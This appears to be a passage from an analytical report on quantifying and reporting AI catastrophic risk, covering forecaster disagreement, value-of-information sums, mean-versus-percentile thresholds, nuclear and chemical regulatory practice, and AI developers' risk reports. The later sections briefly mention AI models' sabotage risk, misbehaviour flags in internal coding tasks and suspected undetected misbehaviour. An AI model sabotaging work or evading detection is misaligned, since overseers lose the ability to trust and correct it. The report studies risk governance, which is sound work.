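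The eight raters were relatively sceptical about AI risk, and some of their forecasts were snap judgements, so the ranking might differ with other raters. The method also took a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews and many questions that the comparison didn't use. In August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the questions to the public in a series that runs until 2100. An answer in 2050 may be highly informative, but it would come too late for a decision due in 2027.

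### What later results have shown

Later results have not settled which group is right. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had also run a larger tournament in 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither specialists nor superforecasters in that tournament materially changed the other side's views. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

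Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated some AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability and specialists 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That result favours the specialists by a factor of almost four. But the two groups were equally accurate across all 38 questions, which gives little reason to prefer either group's view of the year 2100.

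*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, found that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. When both move in the same direction, the gap between them may not shrink. As the 2030 questions resolve, McCaslin and colleagues plan to check whether forecasters change their estimates as much as they said they would. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the 2030 answers should also show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term existential risk.

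Superforecasters and specialists seem to disagree less about more concrete risks. In a forum discussion, *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, FRI's chief executive wrote that the two groups had so far been relatively aligned on AI-related biological and cyber risks. A regulator could more easily find probabilities for those risks that both groups accept and use them to choose between studies.

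### From an evaluation to a decision

To estimate what an AI evaluation is worth in money, an analyst needs a list of possible decisions, a risk model, and an estimate of how likely each test result is under each hypothesis. Developers often have the evaluation but not these inputs. Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, although the code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for state-of-the-art methods.

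A *Bayesian network*, a diagram of uncertain quantities with probabilities for how each depends on others, can connect a test to a risk. Jackson and colleagues note that such networks can update a risk estimate as results arrive from capability tests, attacks by test teams or real incidents. Before running a test, an analyst could use the same network to simulate possible results and check how often they would change the decision. However, large networks are hard to compute and require many expert judgements.

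Straub and colleagues say that most work on calculating the value of information about single inputs comes from medical decision-making, and that engineers have used these calculations less, even though most of their models exist to support decisions.

### Overconfidence, surprises and delay

Errors in a risk model also affect value-of-information estimates based on it. If an overconfident analyst gives the chance of success an error factor of 3 instead of 10, with the same median, the safeguard's expected saving falls from $29 million to about $14 million, so the regulator would not buy it. The estimated value of a study to learn the chance of success also falls, from $8.5 million to $1.9 million, even though the study could reveal the analyst's overconfidence.

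The method also tends to undervalue surprises. In the FRI project, two AI-caused disasters with rising death tolls would have raised the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%. The question still scored low because the median sceptic gave such disasters a probability of only about 0.25%. The low score is partly due to the limitations of measuring changes in belief. If a warning with a 0.25% probability allowed a government to avoid $10 billion of expected losses, watching for it would be worth $25 million. If the true probability were ten times as high, it would be worth $250 million. The Olympiad result shows that good forecasters can give low probabilities to events that soon happen.

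A model can't be used to calculate the value of searching for dangers it omits, because it doesn't include any of the results that such a search could produce. This is a reason to reserve part of a research budget for open-ended testing instead of allocating all of it by each study's estimated value.

The standard formulas leave out the cost of waiting and who pays it. If the regulator in the example leaves the safeguard off for a year while a study runs, the expected net cost is $9.1 million, almost as much as perfect information would gain in a year. If the safeguard is easy to remove, it is better to install it now and reconsider after the study.

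A company that would pay only a tenth of the damage from attacks would expect the safeguard to save it $2.9 million a year for a price of $20 million, so it would buy the safeguard only if the rate were above 0.25. Perfect information would be worth about $0.6 million a year to the company, compared with $10 million to society. Delaying a year would save the company the $20 million price, while other people would bear about $26 million of additional expected damage. The company could therefore gain from asking for more research even if it expected to learn nothing.

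## Should decisions use the mean, the median or an upper percentile?

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 0.02 major AI-assisted attacks a year, or one every 50 years on average. Whether the attack rate in the hypothetical model meets this limit depends on which number the regulator takes from the rate's distribution, such as the mean, the median or an upper percentile.

| Statistic | Attacks per year | Result under a limit of 0.02 |
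|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.010 | Passes |
| Mean | 0.036 | Fails |
| 95th percentile | 0.14 | Fails by a factor of seven |

The true rate has a one-in-three chance of being above the limit, so it is probably acceptable. The mean still fails because it lies near the 79th percentile. The mean also rises if the analyst widens the range around the same median. The rate's error factor is about 14. With a median of 0.01, the mean would pass if the error factor were below about 7, and the 95th percentile would pass only if the error factor were 2 or less.

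The choice of statistic matters mainly because some risk estimates are much wider than others. If all were equally wide, a regulator could reach the same decisions with any of the three statistics by adjusting the limit. For distributions as wide as the running example, a limit of 0.02 on the mean is equivalent to a limit of 0.0055 on the median or 0.077 on the 95th percentile. When widths differ, the ranking of two risks can depend on the statistic. A second hypothetical type of attack, with a median rate of 0.015 and an error factor of 2, has a higher median than the running example but a lower mean (0.016) and a lower 95th percentile (0.03).

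### The case for the mean

If every attack does the same damage, and ten attacks are ten times as bad as one, then

expected yearly damage = damage per attack × mean rate

The mean is the only feature of the rate's distribution that affects the expected damage, so a regulator who makes a single choice and wants the lowest expected cost needs only the mean.

Such a regulator would spend too little or too much on safety if it used any statistic other than the mean. The safeguard in the earlier example prevents 80% of attacks that cost $1 billion each, which saves $29 million a year on average. A regulator using the median rate would pay at most $8 million a year for it, and would reject many safeguards that save more than they cost. A regulator using the 95th percentile would pay up to $113 million a year, almost four times the average saving.

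The argument changes if losses are not proportional to the number of attacks. Ten attacks in one year might be more than ten times as bad as one, because repair crews and emergency reserves would run out. Suppose that harm grows with the square of the number of attacks, k. Measured in units of the harm from a single attack, the expected harm is

E(k²) = E(λ) + E(λ²) = 0.036 + 0.018 = 0.054

If the regulator knew that the rate was exactly 0.036, the expected harm would be 0.038. Uncertainty about the rate therefore raises expected harm by about 40%, although the mean rate is the same. Some regulators build a similar aversion to large accidents into their limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a Dutch nuclear limit of one in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 10 people. For accidents that kill 100, the limit is 100 times lower, at one in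 ten million.

A catastrophe that can happen only once has the opposite effect. The relevant quantity is then the probability that it happens at all. Over ten years, this is 19% for the attack model, compared with 30% if the rate were known to equal its mean. The regulator should still use a mean, but of the probability of catastrophe, instead of multiplying the mean rate by ten.

### Unstable means and irreversible choices

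Some quantities have such heavy tails that their mean depends almost entirely on cases nobody has seen. Suppose the chance of an attack costing more than x million dollars is 1/√x. The median cost is $4 million. The mean is $62 million if no attack can cost more than $1 billion, but $2 billion if the maximum is $1 trillion. An analyst with records of only a few hundred attacks can't tell which maximum is right.

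The mean attack rate would double, from 0.036 to 0.072, if the error factor for the chance of success were 20 instead of 10, but the probability that the rate exceeds the limit would rise only from 33% to 36%. Few experts could say whether their error factor is 10 or 20, so the probability of exceeding the limit is a useful check on a decision based on the mean.

The mean can also mislead when a choice is irreversible and better evidence is on the way. Suppose a developer is considering publishing the weights of an AI model, the internal values that people need to run their own copies. Nobody can take the weights back once they are public. Suppose also that the attack rate in the running example is the extra rate that publication would cause, that each attack costs $1 billion, and that publication brings benefits of $40 million a year. At the mean rate, attacks cost about $36 million a year,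 so publishing now has an expected net benefit of $3.6 million a year, or $36 million over ten years.

If a year of testing would reveal the true rate, the developer could wait and publish only if the rate was below 0.04. There is an 81% chance that it is, and waiting would be worth about $215 million over the remaining nine years. Real tests would be less conclusive, but delay costs only $3.6 million, so even weak evidence could justify it. The mean correctly shows that publishing now is better than never publishing, but it leaves out the value of being able to decide later, which depends on how wide the distribution is and how quickly the developer can learn.

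### Aversion to unknown odds

The expected-value argument assumes that a decision-maker can give every outcome a single probability. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty, and in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which people seem to treat the two differently. In one example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet $100 on drawing a red ball than a black one, but most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

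The first preference suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite, so no single probability for black fits both. The preferred bets have known probabilities of winning, 1/3 and 2/3, and economists call this preference for known probabilities *ambiguity aversion*.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned it into a decision rule in 1989. Under *maxmin expected utility*, a decision-maker calculates each option's expected result under every probability distribution in a set, then picks the option with the best worst case. In the urn, the probability of black could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. In the worst case, a bet on red is worth $33 and a bet on black is worth nothing, so the rule favors red. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth $67 and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth $33 at worst, so the rule favors "black or yellow". These match the two common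 preferences.

For the attack model, the set could contain the four earlier assumptions about how the inputs depend on one another, which give mean rates from 0.023 to 0.22. A regulator who followed the maxmin rule would act on 0.22 and pay up to $177 million a year for the safeguard.

The *minimax regret* rule is less pessimistic. It selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result that was possible in hindsight. Suppose the regulator considers rates from 0.0007 to 0.14, the 90% range with independent inputs. Buying the safeguard for $20 million would waste at most $19 million, while declining it could cost $93 million more than buying it, so the regulator should buy. The regulator would pay up to $57 million under this rule, compared with $29 million under the mean and $113 million under the worst case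 in the range.

### Objections to worst-case rules

Minimax regret can change its recommendation because of an option that nobody would choose. Suppose that three options have these costs:

| Cost in $ million | If attacks are rare | If attacks are common |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0 | 100 |
| Safeguard | 40 | 50 |
| Relax existing controls | −20 | 200 |

If only the first two options are available, the largest regret is $50 million without the safeguard and $40 million with it, so the rule selects the safeguard. Adding the option of relaxing the controls raises the safeguard's largest regret to $60 million, because relaxing them would have saved another $20 million if attacks were rare. The largest regret without the safeguard is still $50 million, so the rule now selects no safeguard, even though relaxing the controls has the largest regret of the three options, at $150 million.

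The maxmin rule can lead people to refuse free information. Suppose someone holds a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, which is worth $50. They have no idea whether a certain safety test is valid, so their set of distributions includes every probability from 0 to 1 that it is. An auditor knows both facts and offers to say whether they match, meaning heads and valid or tails and invalid. If the auditor says yes, the probability of heads equals the probability that the test is valid, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the worst-case value of the bet falls to zero. The same happens if the auditor says no. Someone who strictly follows the rule and updates every distribution in the set would therefore pay up to $50 not to hear the answer. They could avoid this by committing to a plan beforehand, but the plan would then conflict with the choice they would make by applying the rule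 afterwards.

A more practical problem is that the rule gives full weight to the worst model in the set, however implausible. If one analyst added a model with a mean rate of one attack a year, the regulator would be willing to pay up to $800 million a year for the safeguard, even if every other analyst thought that model was almost certainly wrong.

A method from Chowdhary and Dupuis is a compromise. The analyst starts with a best-guess distribution and calculates bounds that hold for every distribution within a chosen distance of it. The distance is measured by *relative entropy*, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. A distance of 0.1 is just large enough to include a distribution with twice the median attack rate and the same spread. Within that distance, the probability that the rate is above 0.02 is at most 55%, compared with 33% under the best guess.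 The regulator still has to choose the distance, but a small one excludes extreme distributions.

Climate and disaster planners often use *robust decision making*, which tests each option in many plausible futures and against several measures of success. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, consider its suitability for advanced AI largely untested. They also think cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to quantify. This is a fair objection to relying on the mean alone, but the worst-case rules also require the harm to be quantified.

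### What nuclear and chemical regulators use

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares mean risk estimates with its limits. *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, its guide for plant owners who want to change the terms of their licences, gives guidelines for the yearly frequency of damage to the reactor core. The NRC will usually consider a change that adds less than one case of core damage per million reactor-years. It considers an increase of between one and ten per million only if the owner can reasonably show that the plant's total is below 100 per million, and it would not normally consider a larger increase.

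The guide uses means because the NRC developed the guidelines to be compared with them. The NRC (1997) had already intended an earlier version of its limit to be compared with mean estimates covering all causes of accidents. Means are also practical because the means for individual causes of accidents can be added to get the mean for all causes.

However, the NRC thinks that means deal adequately with parameter uncertainty but that model uncertainty and missing scenarios need separate treatment. Owners therefore have to show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not significantly change the result, paying particular attention to those that would make it unacceptable. In the 1990 estimates for the Surry plant, for example, the means for internal causes and earthquakes add up to 66 accidents per million reactor-years with one estimate of earthquake hazard, which is below the guideline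 of 100, and 161 with the other.

The NRC also relies on protections that don't depend on the estimate. NUREG-1855, its guide to uncertainty in risk assessments, notes that traditional engineering analyses handle uncertainty through safety margins and *defence in depth* (several layers of protection). NRC staff will not accept a risk assessment as the only evidence that these layers remain balanced, because accidents may happen in unforeseen ways. When uncertainty is high, they expect owners to introduce a change more slowly or in phases. An AI regulator that copied the NRC's use of means without these protections would be much less cautious than the NRC.

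Reactor designers use a stricter test for the analysis of particular accidents, such as the loss of cooling water. Under the *95/95 criterion*, they must be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible outcomes stay within a safety limit, such as a maximum temperature for the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Here the calculation tests one design against a physical limit, so a high percentile is a natural choice. The second 95% allows for the small number of computer runs that designers can afford. If all of n random runs stay within the limit, the designers need

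0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives 59 runs, by the same reasoning as the rule of three for clean tests. With so few runs, the criterion can be much stricter than the 95th percentile itself. The highest attack rate in 59 random draws from the running example would typically be about 0.38, compared with a 95th percentile of 0.14.

Chemical regulators often use upper bounds for a different reason. To estimate how strongly a chemical causes cancer, the US Environmental Protection Agency usually uses an upper confidence limit of about 95% on the extra risk per unit of dose. The data often come from animals given far higher doses than people receive, and the agency would rather overestimate the danger than leave people unprotected. The true risk may be much lower, or even zero.

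This makes sense for deciding which chemicals are clearly safe, but it can distort priorities between well-studied and poorly studied dangers. Suppose one type of attack has a median rate of 0.03 and an error factor of 2, and another has a median of 0.01 and an error factor of 10. The first has the higher mean (0.033 versus 0.027), but the second has the higher 95th percentile (0.1 versus 0.06). A regulator who ranked them by upper bounds would therefore tackle the less harmful one first.

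### Limits and safety margins for AI

A *risk threshold* is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have many such thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite an American limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours for aircraft. The UK considers a member of the public's risk of death from a nuclear plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The acceptable frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year across industries and countries.

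Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set *capability thresholds*, levels of AI ability that trigger extra safety measures. They think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. A company that exceeds a risk threshold could instead have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. Koessler and colleagues do not specify which statistic to compare with the threshold.

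They would allow for uncertainty by setting a lower threshold, with a larger "margin of safety" for more serious and irreversible harm. A regulator who did this and also used an upper percentile would be allowing for the same uncertainty twice. If the limit in the running example were cut from 0.02 to 0.005 and the regulator used the 95th percentile, the attack rate would have to fall by a factor of 28 to comply, compared with a factor of 1.8 under the original limit and the mean.

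The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for advanced AI, also requires a safety margin without giving its size. Companies that sign the code must include the margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it must allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people circumvent. The code names no percentile or other statistic, and could hardly do so, because it accepts purely qualitative estimates such as "moderate".

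American state laws are similarly incomplete as numerical limits, because a risk threshold needs an acceptable probability as well as a damage figure. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to have safety frameworks for severe harms. Jackson and colleagues also describe a proposal to use a Bayesian network to calculate the probability that AI-enabled cyberattacks cross a set threshold, with pauses or audits as possible consequences.

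The limits that companies set for themselves are mostly capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds show that a harm is possible but often leave out what determines its likelihood, such as who would attack and how well the targets are defended. Setting a capability threshold also involves an implicit choice between mean and percentile, because deciding that a certain level of ability is too dangerous requires judging how much uncertainty about its effects to accept.

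The AI Futures Project's suggested cap of 1% a month on existential risk implicitly limits the outside assessors' mean, because a single probability already averages over their uncertainty.

### Who has to prove what

The choice of percentile determines whether the regulator or the developer has to produce the evidence, and it affects the outcome more when epistemic uncertainty is greater. Murray and colleagues give an example of a claim that their models could support, that "we can be 90% confident" expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. If a regulator could act only on claims of this type, it would have to use the 10th percentile. In the running example that is 0.0013 attacks a year, far below the limit of 0.02, so the regulator could not act. If the developer instead had to be 90% confident that the rate was below the limit, it would have to use the 90th percentile, 0.078, and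 could not proceed.

The NRC puts this burden on the plant owner, and the EU's code puts it on the AI company. Before selling a model, a company that signs the code has to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins it used and under what conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. The code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess. This points towards an upper percentile or a wide margin, but the company chooses how high or how wide, and has to justify its choice.

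The choice also affects whether a company wants to learn more. Suppose that a study could reveal the exact chance of success per attempt in the attack model, while the other inputs remained uncertain:

| Statistic compared with the limit | Verdict before the study | Chance that the study reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Pass | 31% |
| Mean | Fail | 61% |
| 95th percentile | Fail | 33% |

The company has a reason to pay for the study if the decision uses the mean or the 95th percentile, but a reason to avoid it if the decision uses the median, because it would then already have permission and could only lose it. A stricter limit on the mean or a looser one on the 95th percentile would change these figures, but a company that already passes would still gain nothing from research that could only count against it. Regulators would have to require such studies.

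### How each rule can be gamed

A company that needs a low risk estimate to release a model has an incentive to make the estimate low. Koessler and colleagues warn that this is easy to do because AI risk estimates are subjective, and that a precise threshold makes the consequences of each estimate obvious.

The mean is vulnerable to false precision. If the experts in the running example changed the error factor for the chance of success from 10 to 3 without new evidence, the mean rate would fall from 0.036 to 0.017, which is below the limit. The 95th percentile would fall only to 0.055 and still exceed it. Percentiles, however, let a company ignore anything less likely than the cut-off. An estimate with a 4% chance of one attack a year and a 96% chance of none has a 95th percentile of zero, although its mean is twice the limit. Requiring both statistics to meet the limit would catch both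 estimates. A company could still reduce the 95th percentile by relabelling ignorance as known variation, as the earlier comparison of the two readings of the chance of success showed.

A maxmin rule can be manipulated through the choice of models. A company would try to exclude models with alarming risk estimates, while an opponent could block almost any release by adding one.

Companies could also divide a risk into smaller parts. Two types of attack with mean rates of 0.018 would each fall below a limit of 0.02, though their combined mean rate is 0.036. Koessler and colleagues describe how the American authorities closed a similar gap for rocket launches by replacing three separate limits of 30 in a million with a combined limit of 100 in a million. AI companies often report only the increase in risk over a baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues note that companies choose different baselines,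 including their own previous model or a competitor's. Many small increases could then add up to a large one without any release breaching a limit. The NRC asks owners whose estimates come close to its guidelines to report the cumulative effect of earlier changes, which would be sensible for AI too.

Koessler and colleagues suggest having regulators check the estimates or requiring companies to use more outside assessors. They also suggest giving each assessor only one step of the risk to estimate, which makes it harder to aim for a particular total. However, splitting the steps mixes the answers of sceptical and worried assessors, which halved the mean attack rate in the earlier example with two experts. It would be safer to have every assessor estimate all the steps without telling them the threshold.

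Chowdhary and Dupuis propose that the parties to a regulatory assessment agree, before anyone collects data, on the best-guess model, how far alternative models may depart from it and which results must hold for all of them. An AI company and its regulator could also agree on the statistic and the limit at that stage, so that neither could choose a convenient one after seeing the results. The company could still supply ranges that are too narrow. The regulator could detect this by testing the calibration of the experts who supplied the ranges on quantities that will soon be known, such as the number of intrusions next quarter.

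## How should a wide range be reported?

A regulator can choose between the mean, the median and an upper percentile only if analysts report more than one of them. Many analysts give only a single number or word. The table shows five ways to report next year's risk in the hypothetical attack model.

| Format | Running example | What a reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Point value | 3.1% chance of at least one attack | How far new evidence could move the figure |
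| Interval | 0.07% to 13% | Which values in the range are most plausible |
| Family of curves | A separate risk curve for each possible attack rate | Whether the model itself is sound |
| Tenfold band | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 | Whether the analyst has ruled out the neighbouring bands |
| Word | "Low" | What the writer would call "medium" |

Describing a probability in words leaves the most room for misunderstanding. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

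*Words or Numbers?* (2025) reviews research which found that people who give forecasts prefer words, because vagueness protects their credibility if they are wrong, while people who receive forecasts prefer numbers. When AI companies assess their own models, they are giving the forecasts and the public is receiving them.

### A family of curves

Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, which gives the chance of each level of damage or more, is also called an *exceedance curve*. If each attack in the running example costs $1 billion, the chances for total damage over ten years are:

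| Attack rate | At least $1 billion | At least $2 billion | At least $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.7% | 0.0025% | 0.000006% |
| Median | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 95th percentile | 75% | 41% | 17% |
| Average over all rates | 19% | 6.6% | 3.2% |

Each of the first three rows represents a single curve, which describes randomness, while the differences between the rows reflect ignorance. Researchers could learn which row is closest to the truth, but they still wouldn't know how many attacks would happen in the decade.

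Most of the 6.6% comes from the possibility that the attack rate is high. If an analyst published only the last row, a reader might think instead that $2 billion of damage would take unusually bad luck.

The National Academies panel on nuclear risk says that analysts must communicate both kinds of uncertainty because they are addressed differently. Reducing ignorance may require more research before a decision, while reducing random false alarms may require a more reliable detector. The panel adds that research can increase uncertainty by uncovering something nobody had considered. A wider range in a later report is therefore not a sign of worse analysis.

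### The Lewis review

According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale attempt to calculate the probability of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system by breaking the catastrophe down into smaller events. It put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. On its main charts of accident risk, the study gave uncertainty factors of five in either direction for probabilities and four for consequences. Its executive summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites.

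In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated". The group blamed inadequate data, the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures, and questionable statistical methods. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it recommended wider use of the study's basic approach. It was harsher about the executive summary, which it thought described the study poorly and had lent itself to misuse.

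In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. The 1990 reactor study reported a mean, a median and the 5th and 95th percentiles for its main results, and kept its two earthquake estimates separate. Readers could see how wide each distribution was and how the two earthquake estimates disagreed, which an average would have hidden.

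### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates likelihood and confidence on separate scales. On the likelihood scale, "very likely" means a probability of 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "unlikely" 0–33% and "very unlikely" 0–10%. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees.

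The IPCC's 2021 report shows why two scales are useful. It gives a "very likely" range of 2 °C to 5 °C for how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. It assigns high confidence to the lower end but only medium confidence to the upper end, a difference that the range alone would not show.

Readers often misunderstand the IPCC's likelihood words. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) gave IPCC sentences to 25 samples of laypeople in 24 countries, in 17 languages. Participants took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each word brought their interpretations closer to the official ones.

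The likelihood scale would work badly for rare catastrophes even if everyone understood it. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0% to 1%, so it gives the same label to a one-in-100 risk of extinction and a one-in-a-million risk. The confidence scale is easier to borrow. An AI developer could report a very low risk with low confidence, which would tell readers that the estimate might soon change. (Belief and Plausibility are another vocabulary for the same purpose.)

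### Do ranges reduce trust?

Organisations sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this with 5,780 people in five experiments, including a replication with a national sample and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only a number, some also saw a numerical range, and others were told in words that the number was uncertain.

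People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. In a later international experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found that a numerical range slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in its source.

Other studies are less consistent. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review, finds that most studies of numerical ranges report no loss of trust. Some report a gain, but one found that ranges reduced trust in science and in policy based on it. The review finds more evidence of harm from vague phrases such as "some uncertainty". According to *From Delays to Densities* (2024), words such as "might" and "perhaps" generally make an author less credible, but people trust descriptions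 of medical research more when they include such words.

These results support using numerical ranges rather than verbal hedges, but they may not fully apply to AI risk. Most of the experiments used ordinary statistics with fairly narrow ranges. A reader who accepts that unemployment might be a little higher than reported may react differently to a risk estimate whose upper end is 200 times its lower end.

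### Tenfold bands

Bands are a compromise between numbers and words. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework, PRA for AI, in which assessors choose one of nine likelihood levels and one of six severity levels for each scenario. Most likelihood levels span a factor of ten. The highest covers probabilities from 1 in 10 to certainty, and the next covers 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. A table then converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

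In the running example, a $1 billion attack has the second-lowest severity level. The average chance of an attack next year, 3.1%, falls in the second-highest likelihood band, which gives a risk level of 5. Using the median attack rate instead gives a chance just below 1%, which falls one band lower and gives a risk level of 4. The 90% range, from 0.07% to 13%, spans four bands, so reporting a single band shows far less uncertainty than the model contains.

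Bands also widen quickly when multiplied. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest breaking a scenario into steps, such as whether a dangerous capability exists, whether someone misuses it and whether harm follows. If all three probabilities are in the highest band, their product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. The published scale also has no level for probabilities between one in 100 million and one in a trillion.

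Very different situations can have the same final risk level. A 50% chance of an accident that kills 100 people and a one-in-a-million chance of one that kills 10 million both score 5. Kaplan and Garrick saw this problem in multiplying probability by consequence.

When members of a team disagree, they compare their reasons and then keep the highest estimate that remains. The report card likewise shows the highest risk level among related scenarios. This prevents averaging from hiding an alarming scenario, but the result is not a central estimate of total risk. If ten independent scenarios each have a 3% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 26%, but the report card would show the same risk level as for one of them.

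The framework's most useful feature for readers is its log. For every scenario, assessors record their main assumptions, the quality of the evidence, known biases and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, PRA for AI's own overview, acknowledges that the probabilities are subjective and that the ready-made categories may anchor assessors' thinking. Outsiders can use the log to look for both problems.

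### Words in developers' risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rates four catastrophic risks in words:

| Risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

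The company gives no probabilities for these ratings, so readers can't tell whether "very low" means one in 1,000 or one in a million. It does explain its reasoning at length. For sabotage, it describes eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe. For each, it lists the factors that make it less likely and grades them as weak, moderate or strong. It also describes conditions that would change its view. For example, it would consider serious sabotage "highly plausible" if AI models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight.

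The ratings don't show how well the evidence supports them. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, although it found weaknesses in the analysis and suspected that some misbehaviour had gone undetected. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the "very low" rating for automated research. Anthropic could have acknowledged such a difference in support by giving separate confidence ratings.

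In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, the company's claims implied that the risk it had analysed was very low, but it chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. This can be reasonable, since a wider distribution around the same median can have a higher mean. But a reader who sees only the two ratings can't tell whether Anthropic now expects more harm or is just less sure.

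The August report also shows why a risk report should state its assumptions. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Because Anthropic had listed such filters among its protections in February, outsiders could see which of its conclusions depended on them.

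OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the main findings in its report on GPT-5.6 are capability labels. OpenAI treats the models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and says its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. "High" describes what a model can do, not how likely it is that anyone will be harmed.

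OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A ratio like this shows progress, but its precision depends on the number of flags. If the flags had fallen from 40 to 20, the 90% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.3 to 0.8, whereas a fall from 4,000 to 2,000 would narrow it to 0.48 to 0.52. The ratio would not give the probability of a catastrophe in either case.

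The EU's code of practice lets companies express a risk as a word, as a matrix of words, or as ranges of percentages and euros. Companies must explain their uncertainties and their assumptions about how people will use the model, and the conditions under which their reasoning would fail. They send the full report to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks.

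| Source | Number | Range | Assumptions | Evidence that would change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Risk level from 0 to 9 | Usually a tenfold band | Required | Partly, through sensitivity to assumptions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None for overall risk | None | Detailed | Partly, through examples |
| OpenAI, main findings on GPT-5.6 | Capability label instead | None | That safeguards work | Reaching a higher capability threshold |
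| EU code of practice | Optional | Optional | Required | Required |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Agreed standards for reporting would also help, but there is little research on them. Ziosi and colleagues left communication and reporting out of their review of open problems to keep the review manageable.

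### Do numbers lend false precision?

Many people distrust numerical estimates of AI risk because "3%" sounds like a measurement. Readers may also remember the number and forget the range, much as the summary of the 1975 reactor study got more attention than the study's caveats. Wisakanto and colleagues chose bands partly to avoid false precision.

Replacing the number with a word hides the imprecision without reducing it. A company that releases a model because the risk is "low" has still judged the risk to be below some level, but nobody else knows the level. Outsiders can compare a number with other estimates and, for common events, with what happens, but they can't easily show that "low" was wrong.

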